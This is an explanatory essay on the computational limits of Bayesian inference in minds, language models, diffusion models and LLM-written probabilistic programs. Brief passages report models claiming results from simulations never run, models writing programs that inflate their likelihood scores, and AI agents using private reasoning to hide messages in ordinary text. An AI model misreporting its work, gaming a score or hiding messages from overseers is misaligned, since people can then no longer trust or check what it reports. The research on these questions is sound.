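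The second and third premises rest on hardness theorems, and therefore on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Kwisthout and colleagues use the problem of finding the most probable explanation. For the wet lawn, the most probable explanation is rain without the sprinkler, which accounts for 180 of the 280 wet mornings. In large models, finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one nearly as probable. Even finding an explanation whose posterior probability exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

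The conclusion depends on the word "arbitrary". Kwisthout and colleagues do not oppose Bayesian models, and they accept that the mind probably uses quick approximations. They also explain why researchers often find that their approximate algorithms run fast. Such algorithms work well only on the kinds of problem for which inference is tractable, and a theory of the mind should specify those kinds. Replies to their argument can usefully be judged by whether they meet this requirement.

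### A theory of the goal, not the procedure

Many Bayesian psychologists, including Baker and colleagues, say that their theories describe what the mind computes and not how, a distinction they take from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Baker and colleagues' program considers every combination of beliefs and desires, which they agree could be intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that people might alternate, updating their view of the student's desires given the beliefs, then of the beliefs given the desires.

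This is a good answer to the objection that people do not seem to think through thousands of combinations, but it does not answer the tractability argument, because the problem is NP-hard whatever method is used to solve it. If people's answers were close to the posterior in every model, their brains would be solving NP-hard problems. The reply does not include any restriction that would make the problem easier.

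### Deciding from one sample

A second reply is that people do not need the whole posterior. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people act on very few samples from it, often just one.

In one set of experiments, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new ones. The proportion of people who put each object in a category closely matched a Bayesian model that averages over all possible rules. But each person seemed to use only one or a few rules rather than average over all of them, and more probable rules were used more often. Similarly, when people guess the total baking time of a cake that went into the oven 45 minutes ago, their guesses are spread out like samples from the posterior.

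Deciding from one sample costs less accuracy than one might expect. Suppose there are two options, and the better one is right with probability p. Someone who knows the posterior always chooses it and is right with probability p. Someone who draws one sample chooses it with probability p, and is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 0.7, this is 0.58 instead of 0.7. Vul and colleagues average over all values of p from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Their formula then gives:

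| Samples per decision | Probability of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.714 |
| unlimited | 0.750 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement, and drawing more takes time that could go to other decisions. Suppose a sample takes one second, acting takes five, a right choice gains one point and a wrong choice loses one. In ten minutes, a person who draws one sample per decision makes 100 decisions and gains a net 33 points or so. A person who draws three makes 75 decisions and gains 30. Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

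Whether a few samples are enough depends on the stakes. If there is a 1% chance that a car is coming, five samples will miss it 95% of the time, and a mistake would be far worse than losing a few seconds. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that the availability bias, in which people overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind, may be a rational use of limited time. If extreme events come to mind more often than they happen, a small sample is less likely to leave out the ones that matter most. This approach is called resource-rational analysis because it looks for the best use of limited time and mental effort.

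Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, argues that such a mind is not approximately Bayesian on any reasonable understanding of approximation. Someone who draws one sample after seeing the wet lawn will think either "rain" or "no rain", and neither is close to a probability of 0.71. Vul and colleagues could answer that the person's decisions are close to the best possible even if the beliefs are not.

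A bigger problem for the tractability argument is that Vul and colleagues assume people can draw samples from the posterior at all. With a detailed observation, QUERY can take a billion billion tries to produce one sample, so drawing one instead of 1,000 still leaves far too much work.

No general method can make every sample fast to compute, unless randomised programs can solve NP problems quickly. In the model that uses an extra coin to count a formula's solutions, each posterior sample has a = 1 with probability at least 1/2 if the formula has a solution, and never if it has none. Ten samples would therefore be enough to tell whether a solution exists, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. So this reply explains why people might need only a few samples, but it needs a further restriction to explain how they get them quickly. Perhaps experience has taught people to make initial guesses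 that are already close to the posterior, as a trained network can.

### Restricting the problems

The remaining reply is that everyday problems are not arbitrary. Kwisthout and colleagues also recommend this reply, and they name one restriction that is known to make inference tractable, low treewidth. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

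This reply meets the test only if everyday problems have low treewidth. The walk to the food trucks involves few unknowns, but nobody has a model of a kitchen, or of an argument between friends, that would let us measure its treewidth. Other restrictions are possible, such as the noisy-OR rule, which makes diagnosis fast when the patient has few symptoms.

A proposed restriction should also predict where people will fail. Experimenters could give people problems with the same number of unknowns but different connections, such as predicting floods in gardens laid out in a row or in a grid. If common sense depends on low treewidth, people's answers should be much further from the correct posterior on large grids than on rows with the same number of gardens.

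The close fits in the published experiments cannot settle whether human common sense works this way. To compare people's judgments with a posterior, researchers first have to calculate it or estimate it well, so they have mostly tested people on problems that a computer can solve.

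## Conditioning language models and image generators

In most of the earlier examples, somebody had to write the prior as a program. Language models and image generators instead learn their priors from large collections of text and pictures, which cover everyday subjects such as kitchens, illnesses and arguments between friends. Running such a model forwards is quick, but conditioning it on an observation is a separate problem, and the limits on inference still apply.

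### What a prompt conditions on

Most language models are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a neural network calculates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

P(x₁x₂...xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | x₁...xₙ₋₁).

This makes it easy to condition on how a text begins. To sample from the texts that start with "It rained all night, so", we give the model those words and let it continue. We never have to reject a run, however improbable the opening is.

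Conditioning on how a text ends is much harder. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens before the last, an exact calculation would have to sum over about 10⁴⁷ possible openings. Filling a gap in the middle of a text is similarly difficult, because the words after the gap are evidence about what came before them.

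Putting a request in the prompt does not solve this problem. If we ask for a line of exactly twelve syllables, we condition on a text that begins with that request, not on the line having twelve syllables, so a line of eleven can still be a correct sample given the prompt. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) point out that language models often miss such targets by one syllable, or produce a near rhyme instead of a rhyme. (This is Pierre Roy, not the Daniel Roy who helped to devise QUERY.) They consider these failures consistent with their theorems about the difficulty of conditioning. I agree, but failures in a single line of verse may have a simpler explanation, such as bad counting.

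### A text length that counts solutions

The main theorem uses a model that writes the values of a formula's variables. The earlier formula F, for example, is true for two of the eight combinations of x, y and z. For F, the model writes three random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make F true, it writes an end marker next; otherwise, it writes a filler symbol before the end marker. The text therefore has four symbols, counting the end marker, with probability 2/8.

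For a formula with m variables and s solutions, the text has length m + 1 with probability s/2ᵐ. Anyone who could calculate this probability exactly for every such model could count the solutions of any formula, so the calculation is #P-hard.

Sampling is also hard because every text of length m + 1 contains a solution, so quickly producing one would quickly solve the formula, which is NP-hard. Pachet and Roy also show that finding the most probable text is NP-hard. They use a coin flip to select one of two filler symbols, which splits the probability of each failed combination between two texts. For F, each text with a solution then has probability 1/8, and any other text has probability 1/16.

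Each step is simple, since the model only has to check a formula and the condition only concerns the length of the text. A condition like this would be easy to handle in the model of rain on successive nights, because tomorrow's weather depends only on tonight's. A language model's next token can depend on every earlier token, so the method that works for the rain model doesn't work in general.

The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every autoregressive model. Nobody would train this particular model on purpose, but a capable chatbot could imitate it if the prompt contained the formula and the instructions, so hard cases do not require an unusual network. The theorem does not establish how hard ordinary requests are.

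### Masking forbidden tokens

Software often needs a language model's output in a fixed format, such as a database query. The usual method is masking, in which the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step and rescales the others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services, including OpenAI's, use this kind of method.

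Masking can give valid texts the wrong probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes two words. The first is "heavy" with probability 0.8 or "light" with probability 0.2. The second is "rain" with probability 0.1 after "heavy" and 0.6 after "light". We require the second word to be "rain".

| Text | Model's probability | Correct probability given "rain" | Probability with masking |
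|---|---|---|---|
| heavy rain | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| light rain | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Masking changes nothing in the first step, because "rain" can follow either word. In the second step, it forces "rain". It does not adjust for how unlikely "rain" was after "heavy", so it produces the less probable text four times as often as the other.

The error can be larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five random bits, and a grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 because it is the only allowed string that starts with 0.

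*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that correct conditioning requires multiplying each token's probability by the probability that the model will then complete the text validly. These factors are 0.1 and 0.6 in the rain example, but in general they are the same kind of probability that Pachet and Roy proved #P-hard to compute.

Masking may also fail to produce a valid text. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening brackets, which is allowed at every step, until it runs out of space to close them.

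Some newer language models start with all tokens hidden and reveal them over several steps, in any order. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that even if a program conditions each step exactly, using the network's current predictions, the finished texts still have the wrong probabilities because the predictions change after every step.

### Correcting the bias

We can correct the rain example with weights. If masking produces ten texts, about eight will be "heavy rain" and two "light rain". We give each text a weight equal to the probability that the model originally gave to the tokens allowed at each step. The "heavy rain" texts get 0.1 each, or 0.8 in total, and the "light rain" texts get 0.6 each, or 1.2 in total. "Heavy rain" then has 0.8 of the total weight of 2, which is the correct 40%.

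Sequential Monte Carlo lets a program apply such weights while the model is still writing, so it can drop unpromising texts early and copy better ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for language models and reports that it takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard way of looking for probable texts.

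Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, added checks that are too slow to run for every possible next token. For example, their system runs a partly written Python program to see whether it crashes. With ten texts at a time, they measured these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Model alone | With masking | Full method |
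|---|---|---|---|
| Write a robot's goal in a formal language | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Write drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Write Python for data analysis | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
| Write database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

In three of the four tasks, the method let a small model beat one more than eight times its size. But much of the gain came from the extra checks, which gave the system information that the model alone didn't have. Correcting the bias of masking had a smaller effect. It raised the score for database queries from 0.559 to 0.597 and did not improve the score for the robot's goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be less severe for formal languages like these than for ordinary prose.

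Sequential Monte Carlo works better if the program that proposes tokens can look ahead. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states much like the one for the rainy nights, to imitate the language model. If a machine with finitely many states can check the format, a program can calculate exactly how likely this simpler model is to finish a text validly. They use this probability to guide the language model, and the weights correct for differences between the two models. In their tests, this method needed significantly fewer parallel texts than masking to get close to the correct distribution.

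### Steering towards a tone

A grammar cannot define politeness or toxicity, so developers usually train a separate neural network, called a verifier, to score finished texts for such qualities. The simplest way to use a verifier is to generate N texts and keep the one with the best score, a method called best-of-N.

Ahmed and colleagues instead estimate, for each likely next token, how the finished text would score. Their method, SConE, drafts one possible continuation and builds a simplified model of similar sentences, in which the word at each position is independent of the others. It also replaces the verifier with a straight-line approximation that is accurate near the draft. These simplifications let it calculate the average score of all the similar sentences without generating them. SConE then favours the tokens with better averages.

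They tested this on a small Llama model with 400 prompts and ten continuations of each. Without control, 37.25% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Best-of-N reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE to 0.25%. For film reviews, SConE raised the average score for positive sentiment from 57 to 93. It is unclear how much better this is than best-of-N, because the paper reports inconsistent results for that method. The table gives an average score of 61, but the text gives an average lowest score of 71, and these cannot both be right.

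The same verifier steered and graded the texts, so these results show that SConE satisfies the verifier, but not that it produces acceptable texts in the proportions that conditioning requires. Turing's random search for a number had the same limitation. Someone who wants one polite reply may not care about the proportions, but they matter to a developer who wants to know what a model's rare failures look like.

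### PosteriorBench

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing methods get the proportions right. They generated 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and searched the billion responses for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The responses that show a behaviour are exact samples from the posterior. The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing one prompt with one behaviour, with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

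For each task, a method has to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Its main score is D, the divergence of the posterior from the sampler's successful outputs, which is high if the sampler misses typical examples. The reverse divergence is high if the sampler produces examples that the original model would hardly ever write. In one task, the prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means and the behaviour is swearing, which has a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵:

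| Method | Model runs needed to build the sampler | D | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model further on genuine examples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Select the best of many instructions written by another AI | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Add a fixed vector to the network's internal activity | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The selected instruction makes the model swear often, but not in the ways it would under the posterior. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for importance sampling, we would need at least exp(25.1), or about 80 billion, samples from this proposal to estimate anything reliably about the posterior. Plain rejection sampling finds a genuine example about once in 18,000 runs.

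The further-trained model is a good proposal because it needs only a few hundred samples, but building it takes 3.7 million runs. Rejection would produce about 200 genuine examples in that many runs, so training is worthwhile only for someone who needs many more examples.

The other tasks show a similar pattern. Methods that don't train the model stop improving after about 100,000 runs, and further training on genuine examples overtakes them only after about a million. At about 500,000 runs, training on genuine examples gives an average D of 10.0, compared with 13.5 for the best of five training methods that are more elaborate. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful. On two models with around 30 billion parameters, they tried only the methods that need less computation, and the divergences were also high.

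A benchmark cannot prove that a better method is impossible. These tasks are also easier than those in the hardness theorems, since rejection sampling can solve all of them with enough runs.

### Writing in the wrong order

Conditioning can be necessary even when nobody imposes a condition. Suppose the task is to print a random product of two large primes, followed by the primes. An ordinary program can pick the primes, multiply them, and then print the product and the primes. A model that writes from left to right, with no memory except the text so far, has to print the product first and then factorise it.

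*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If f is a one-way function and X is a random string, no efficient left-to-right sampler without private memory can come close to the distribution of f(X) followed by X. This holds for any training method. A sampler that can insert tokens anywhere can produce the distribution by writing X first and then putting f(X) in front of it. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, however, even samplers that insert tokens cannot produce some distributions that an ordinary program can sample quickly.

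They also describe exactly which distributions an efficient left-to-right sampler can produce. Roughly, the next token must never look much more random to a fast program than it really is. This condition can fail when a string X comes after f(X), because f(X) may determine X completely while X still looks random to a fast program.

Private memory helps, but a small amount doesn't help much. A sampler without memory can imitate one with k bits of memory if it is about 2ᵏ times as large, so ten bits reduce the required size by at most a factor of about a thousand. Arnon and colleagues see a possible safety benefit, since AI agents with very little private memory and no shared secrets could not use certain cryptographic methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. But a model that reasons privately before it answers has far more memory. It could write down the primes in its private reasoning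 and then print their product first.

### Image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a neural network learns to remove varying amounts of noise from pictures. To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it in small steps. This procedure samples quickly from the prior over pictures.

Many applications require the posterior. For instance, a hospital scanner may take only some of the measurements that would determine an image, and a program has to fill in the rest. Rejection sampling would work in principle, but the number of tries it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

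Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that, if one-way functions exist, no fast method of posterior sampling works for every prior that a diffusion model can sample. Their prior encodes a random string s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function, so conditioning on f(s) again means inverting f.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a network of reasonable size can remove noise from these "pictures", since otherwise the prior would be hard to sample too. Gupta and colleagues encode each bit of f(s) as a number on a fine grid, and shift the grid by half a step for one of the two bit values. Heavy noise hides the shift, so the network can ignore the shift. With light noise, the network can round to the nearest grid point. Removing noise is therefore easy in both cases, but an accurate measurement still reveals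 the shift and therefore the bit.

Rejection is close to the best possible general method under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. Sequential Monte Carlo would then need exponentially many particles in the worst case.

### What a rough first guess can do

The causes of a real picture are probably easier to infer than the input of a one-way function. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, prove that posterior sampling takes only polynomial time if the network's estimates are accurate enough and the prior is sufficiently log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, as a bell curve's does.

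A prior over all pictures has many separate peaks, so it isn't log-concave. But the method also works if the prior is nearly log-concave around the true picture and we already have a rough reconstruction of it. The program first uses the diffusion model to find a plausible picture near the rough one. It then moves that picture in small, partly random steps towards agreement with the measurements. It treats the measurements as very noisy at first and as more accurate later.

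A rough guess makes even the cryptographic example easy. In a simplified version, the possible pictures cluster around points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and any two of these points are at least 1 apart. A guess within 1/3 of the truth therefore identifies the right point. Xun, Gupta and Price suggest that finding the right region may be the only hard part of posterior sampling.

Under their conditions, if any method, however slow, can usually recover the picture to within a distance r, theirs can usually get within 2r in polynomial time. In medical imaging, older reconstruction methods can often supply the rough guess. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the prior over real scans is nearly log-concave around each image.

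*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs no rough guess but has a weaker goal. Under mild assumptions, the method samples in polynomial time from a distribution close to the posterior we would get from a slightly noisier prior. This distribution is also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the log densities.

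A low Fisher divergence alone doesn't guarantee that a sampler produces pictures in the right proportions. Suppose two very different pictures fit a scan, and one is nine times as probable as the other. A sampler that produces both equally often has almost the right slopes everywhere, so its Fisher divergence is close to zero even though its proportions are badly wrong. The first property limits such errors, but only relative to the noisier prior. If the added noise blurs a detail that determines which picture is more probable, the method can still get the proportions wrong.

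## AI systems that write a model and then reason with it

A language model can write about almost any everyday situation, but conditioning it on evidence is hard. A probabilistic program is often easier to condition, but Freer and colleagues could not say how a reasoner would get one for a situation that nobody had programmed. One way to combine the two is to have a language model write a small program for the situation. An inference engine, software that computes or samples the posterior of any program it receives, then conditions the program on the evidence.

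### From a story to a posterior

Wong, Grand and colleagues, including several of Church's creators, proposed this design in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). Their first example is a story about a tug-of-war in which Josh beats Lio, then Alex, and then both of them as a team. The listener wants to know whether Gabe, a newcomer, would beat Josh.

A Church program describes the matches much as the earlier table tennis program did. In this program, players' strengths have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and each player has a different probability, from 0 to 1, of being lazy in a match.

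Codex, a language model trained on code, receives this program, a few sample translations and the story. It turns each result into a condition, however the story words it, and the listener's question into a query. For example, it translates "could not beat" as the negation of the program's function for winning.

Church then runs the program until 1,000 runs fit all three results, which is the same rejection sampling that QUERY uses. In these runs, Josh's average strength is a little under 70, and Gabe beats Josh 23.9% of the time. (With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the decimal means little.)

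Suppose Gabe beats Josh. As in table tennis, the win is stronger evidence of Gabe's ability if the listener hears that Josh is rarely lazy than if they hear that he often slacks off.

The translation affects the answers too, because the language model has to put numbers on vague words. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, which includes 31% of players. A threshold of 70 would be just as reasonable, but only 16% of players are above it.

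### Writing the whole program

In the tug-of-war example, people wrote the program and Codex only translated the sentences. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write the program as well. They hypothesize that people build a small, temporary model for each question, containing only what seems relevant.

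Suppose we give the language model a description of a tournament in which Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. The model first translates this into a condition that uses a function not yet defined, `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`. It then writes eight versions of the missing background in plain English, each with a list of what depends on what, and keeps the version it scores highest. Finally, it writes a program that defines all the functions. In one such program, athletes have a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete competes at 70% of normal strength.

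Wong and colleagues compared this system with people in three experiments in which participants read sports stories, judged the athletes' strengths and efforts, and predicted new matches. In the first, with 78 participants, the text explained how strength and effort determine who wins. In the second, with 80, the text left out most of this explanation. In the third, 20 participants read stories that included a detail made up by other volunteers, such as an energy drink or a bad night's sleep.

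The system's answers generally matched people's answers about as closely as two halves of the participants matched each other. The same language model without a program usually did worse, even when it reasoned in words first, and the gap was largest for stories with made-up details. In the biathlon stories, however, the two did about equally well. The language model alone tended to give surprising results too much weight, so a single unexpected loss could reverse its answer about who was faster. One upset is only weak evidence about speed in a program that allows for low effort.

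In the third experiment, strangers supplied the details, which partly answers the complaint by Marcus and Davis that researchers choose tasks to suit their models. But the researchers kept only 9 of 81 comments, all about a single athlete and none about things like the weather. The system also had trouble with the order of events, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it ready-made functions for this. They did not compare the system with a model trained to reason at length, though they expect such a model would do better than Llama alone.

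### What the design does about the limits

Wong and colleagues propose building a new model for each question, partly because inference in a small program takes little computation, whereas conditioning on everything a person knows would take far too long. Limiting inference to small programs is also the kind of restriction that Kwisthout and colleagues said Bayesian theories of the mind should specify.

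Rejection sampling can be slow even in a small program. If the match results in a story have a joint probability of 1/8, each accepted run takes eight tries on average. Adding Kay's injury, which has a probability of 5%, raises the average to 160. In the third experiment, Wong and colleagues drew 500 samples for each story instead of 1,000 because unusual details made sampling slow.

The noncomputability theorem rarely matters here, because the observations in these stories are mostly events with positive probability, like "Fey and Ollie lost". To condition on an exact finishing time, the language model would have to write an observation with a density, such as a bell curve for timing errors.

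Learned proposals reduce the number of samples needed. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) represents each hypothesis as a short English description and a Python function. A language model proposes hypotheses, and sequential Monte Carlo weights and revises them as examples arrive. The paper tests this method on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals at a time, the method predicted which rules people would find hard far better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates.

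Keeping so few hypotheses also reproduces some human mistakes. People who see 30, 31 and 33 guess that the rule is "numbers around 30", and they tend to stick to this even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact posterior for this model would not depend on the order of the numbers. Reducing the number of hypotheses from 70 to 20 made the system behave like people distracted by a memory task.

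### Finding the program someone has in mind

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses examples of inputs and outputs to infer which program a user wants. In effect, the method is QUERY with a language model as the prior program. The language model writes Python programs, and the condition accepts those that give the right output for every example so far. The system then asks the user for the output on the input that should best separate the remaining candidates. It stops when one group of equivalent candidates has more than half the probability.

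No general algorithm can decide whether a candidate program halts or whether two candidates always give the same output. Chan and Cotterell therefore give every program a time limit and compare programs only on a finite sample of inputs. A correct program that is too slow counts as wrong, and two programs count as equivalent if they differ only outside the sample.

A good prior keeps the number of questions small. Suppose the right group starts with probability 1/1,000, and each answer always rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Chan and Cotterell's theorem then guarantees that the system stops after at most nine questions.

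They tested the method on 1,114 Python functions, comparing it with an agent in which the language model itself decides what to ask and when to stop. Each run started with ten examples and could ask for up to 20 more. The table shows the results for four of their six language models:

| Language model | Functions found by the agent | Functions found by the new method | Examples used by the agent | Examples used by the new method |
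|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. The more general problem is that every language model's prior was overconfident. The group of candidates to which it gave the highest probability was right far less often than that probability implied. If a wrong group starts with more than half the probability, the system stops without asking any questions.

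### When the program is wrong

Correct conditioning can still give wrong answers if the program describes the world incorrectly. In the example with Kay's shoulder, the language model's background text gives a tug-of-war team the average strength of its members, so two people with strengths of 60 and 40 would lose to one person with a strength of 55. The mistake makes no difference when teams are the same size, so it would go unnoticed in many stories. The system has a language model score the background text, but it checks only that the finished program runs and produces answers.

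Generating several programs might help, but only if they make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues found that theirs varied too little and stayed too close to the examples in the prompt. *PPDL* (2026) presents a programming language that treats each call to a language model as a random choice. Users can switch between majority voting, importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo without rewriting their program. The spread of the results gives them some idea of the uncertainty, but they can't use it to detect a mistake that every call makes.

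Another remedy is to choose the program that gives the data the highest probability. This can go wrong if the probabilities don't add up to one. For example, a program could give heads and tails a probability of 0.9 each. It would score higher than a correct model of a fair coin, which gives each 0.5, without predicting how the coin will land. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) reports that language models write programs with this flaw, and defines what a programming language must guarantee to rule them out.

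A generated program may also fail to stop. For example, if a program for nested expressions puts two further expressions inside each one with probability 0.6, and none otherwise, it runs forever with probability 1/3. The search method in *Stochastic Summaries* penalises candidates in proportion to their probability of running forever.

### Reasoning without a program

Writing a program may be unnecessary, because language models now do a great deal of common-sense reasoning without one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can also follow Bayes' rule.

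The first test was whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.1 for two bets that together return exactly 1. Filbry and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in three language models' forecasts of future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers were usually inconsistent more than half the time. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4.

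They then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated all the relevant probabilities, and the model had to choose experiments and update its beliefs. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model's final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program's. With reasoning, the newer models' updates were almost exact, and Gemma 4 did as well as the Bayesian program.

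A harder version had no formula for the posterior. The models identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and some reported results from simulations that never happened. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working sampler and matched the Bayesian program again.

This is a strong result for language models, but it doesn't show that they don't need programs. When Gemini used Python, it did much the same as the systems above, writing a probabilistic program and running it. The prompt had also supplied the model of the world, which is the part Freer and colleagues left open.

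Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used programs only during training. They had a language model write nearly 15,000 scenarios and a program for each, then computed the posteriors. They trained small language models to produce these posteriors directly, which is a form of amortised inference.

Training raised one model's R² (the squared correlation) with people's answers from 0.509 to 0.775 on sports stories whose patterns of results were not in the training data. The 2025 system by Wong and colleagues scored 0.769. The similar scores make a close fit to human judgements harder to interpret. People may run something like a program in their heads, or they may have learned from experience what such a program would output, and both explanations fit the answers about equally well.

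Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, was further from the programs' answers than a small Llama model was before training. The good results on proteins came from a different task, in which the prompts stated every probability. A sports story leaves the reader to guess how much strengths vary and how often athletes make little effort, so a model can reason well and still disagree with the program because it guessed differently.

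### Children and the Turing test

In 2012, Freer and colleagues wrote that no AI system could reproduce "any nontrivial fraction of the inferences made regularly by children". This is no longer true for inferences that people can put into words. HellaSwag, for example, tests whether a system can choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a score of 95.3% for GPT-4, about the same as people's. The questions are public, so models may have seen some of them in training, but language models also handle newly written stories.

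Wong and colleagues point out that language models generally train on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, while infants reason about objects and other people's goals before they can talk. A model could therefore match a child's answers without explaining how a child could learn to give them from so little data.

Freer and colleagues also wrote that the Turing test "remains resistant to attack", but *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, later reported that GPT-4.5 passed it. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Turing had predicted in 1950 that machines would one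 day fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

Passing this test shows that a machine can sound like a person in a short conversation. It is weaker evidence of common sense, because judges can rely on tone and personality and may never ask a question that needs much inference.

### The same limits apply

A language model is a program, so the noncomputability theorem applies to it, whether or not it reasons step by step or runs code. The intractability result also applies, because a prompt can describe the earlier coin-flipping model for any logical formula, and a chatbot that always gave roughly the right posterior would be solving an NP-hard problem. Longer reasoning helps with small formulas, but the time it takes may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

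The protein experiment does not contradict this. Filbry and colleagues call the harder posteriors "analytically intractable", meaning that no formula gives them. An ordinary simulation was enough with only eight classes to compare.

The difficulty remains even when a system writes a small program for each question. If a language model could always pick out the relevant facts quickly, and the resulting program always gave nearly the same answer as a full model, the two together would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem. So on some questions, such a system must either take too long or leave out something that matters. When it leaves something out, people may at least find the mistake by reading the program, as with the averaged strengths in the tug-of-war.
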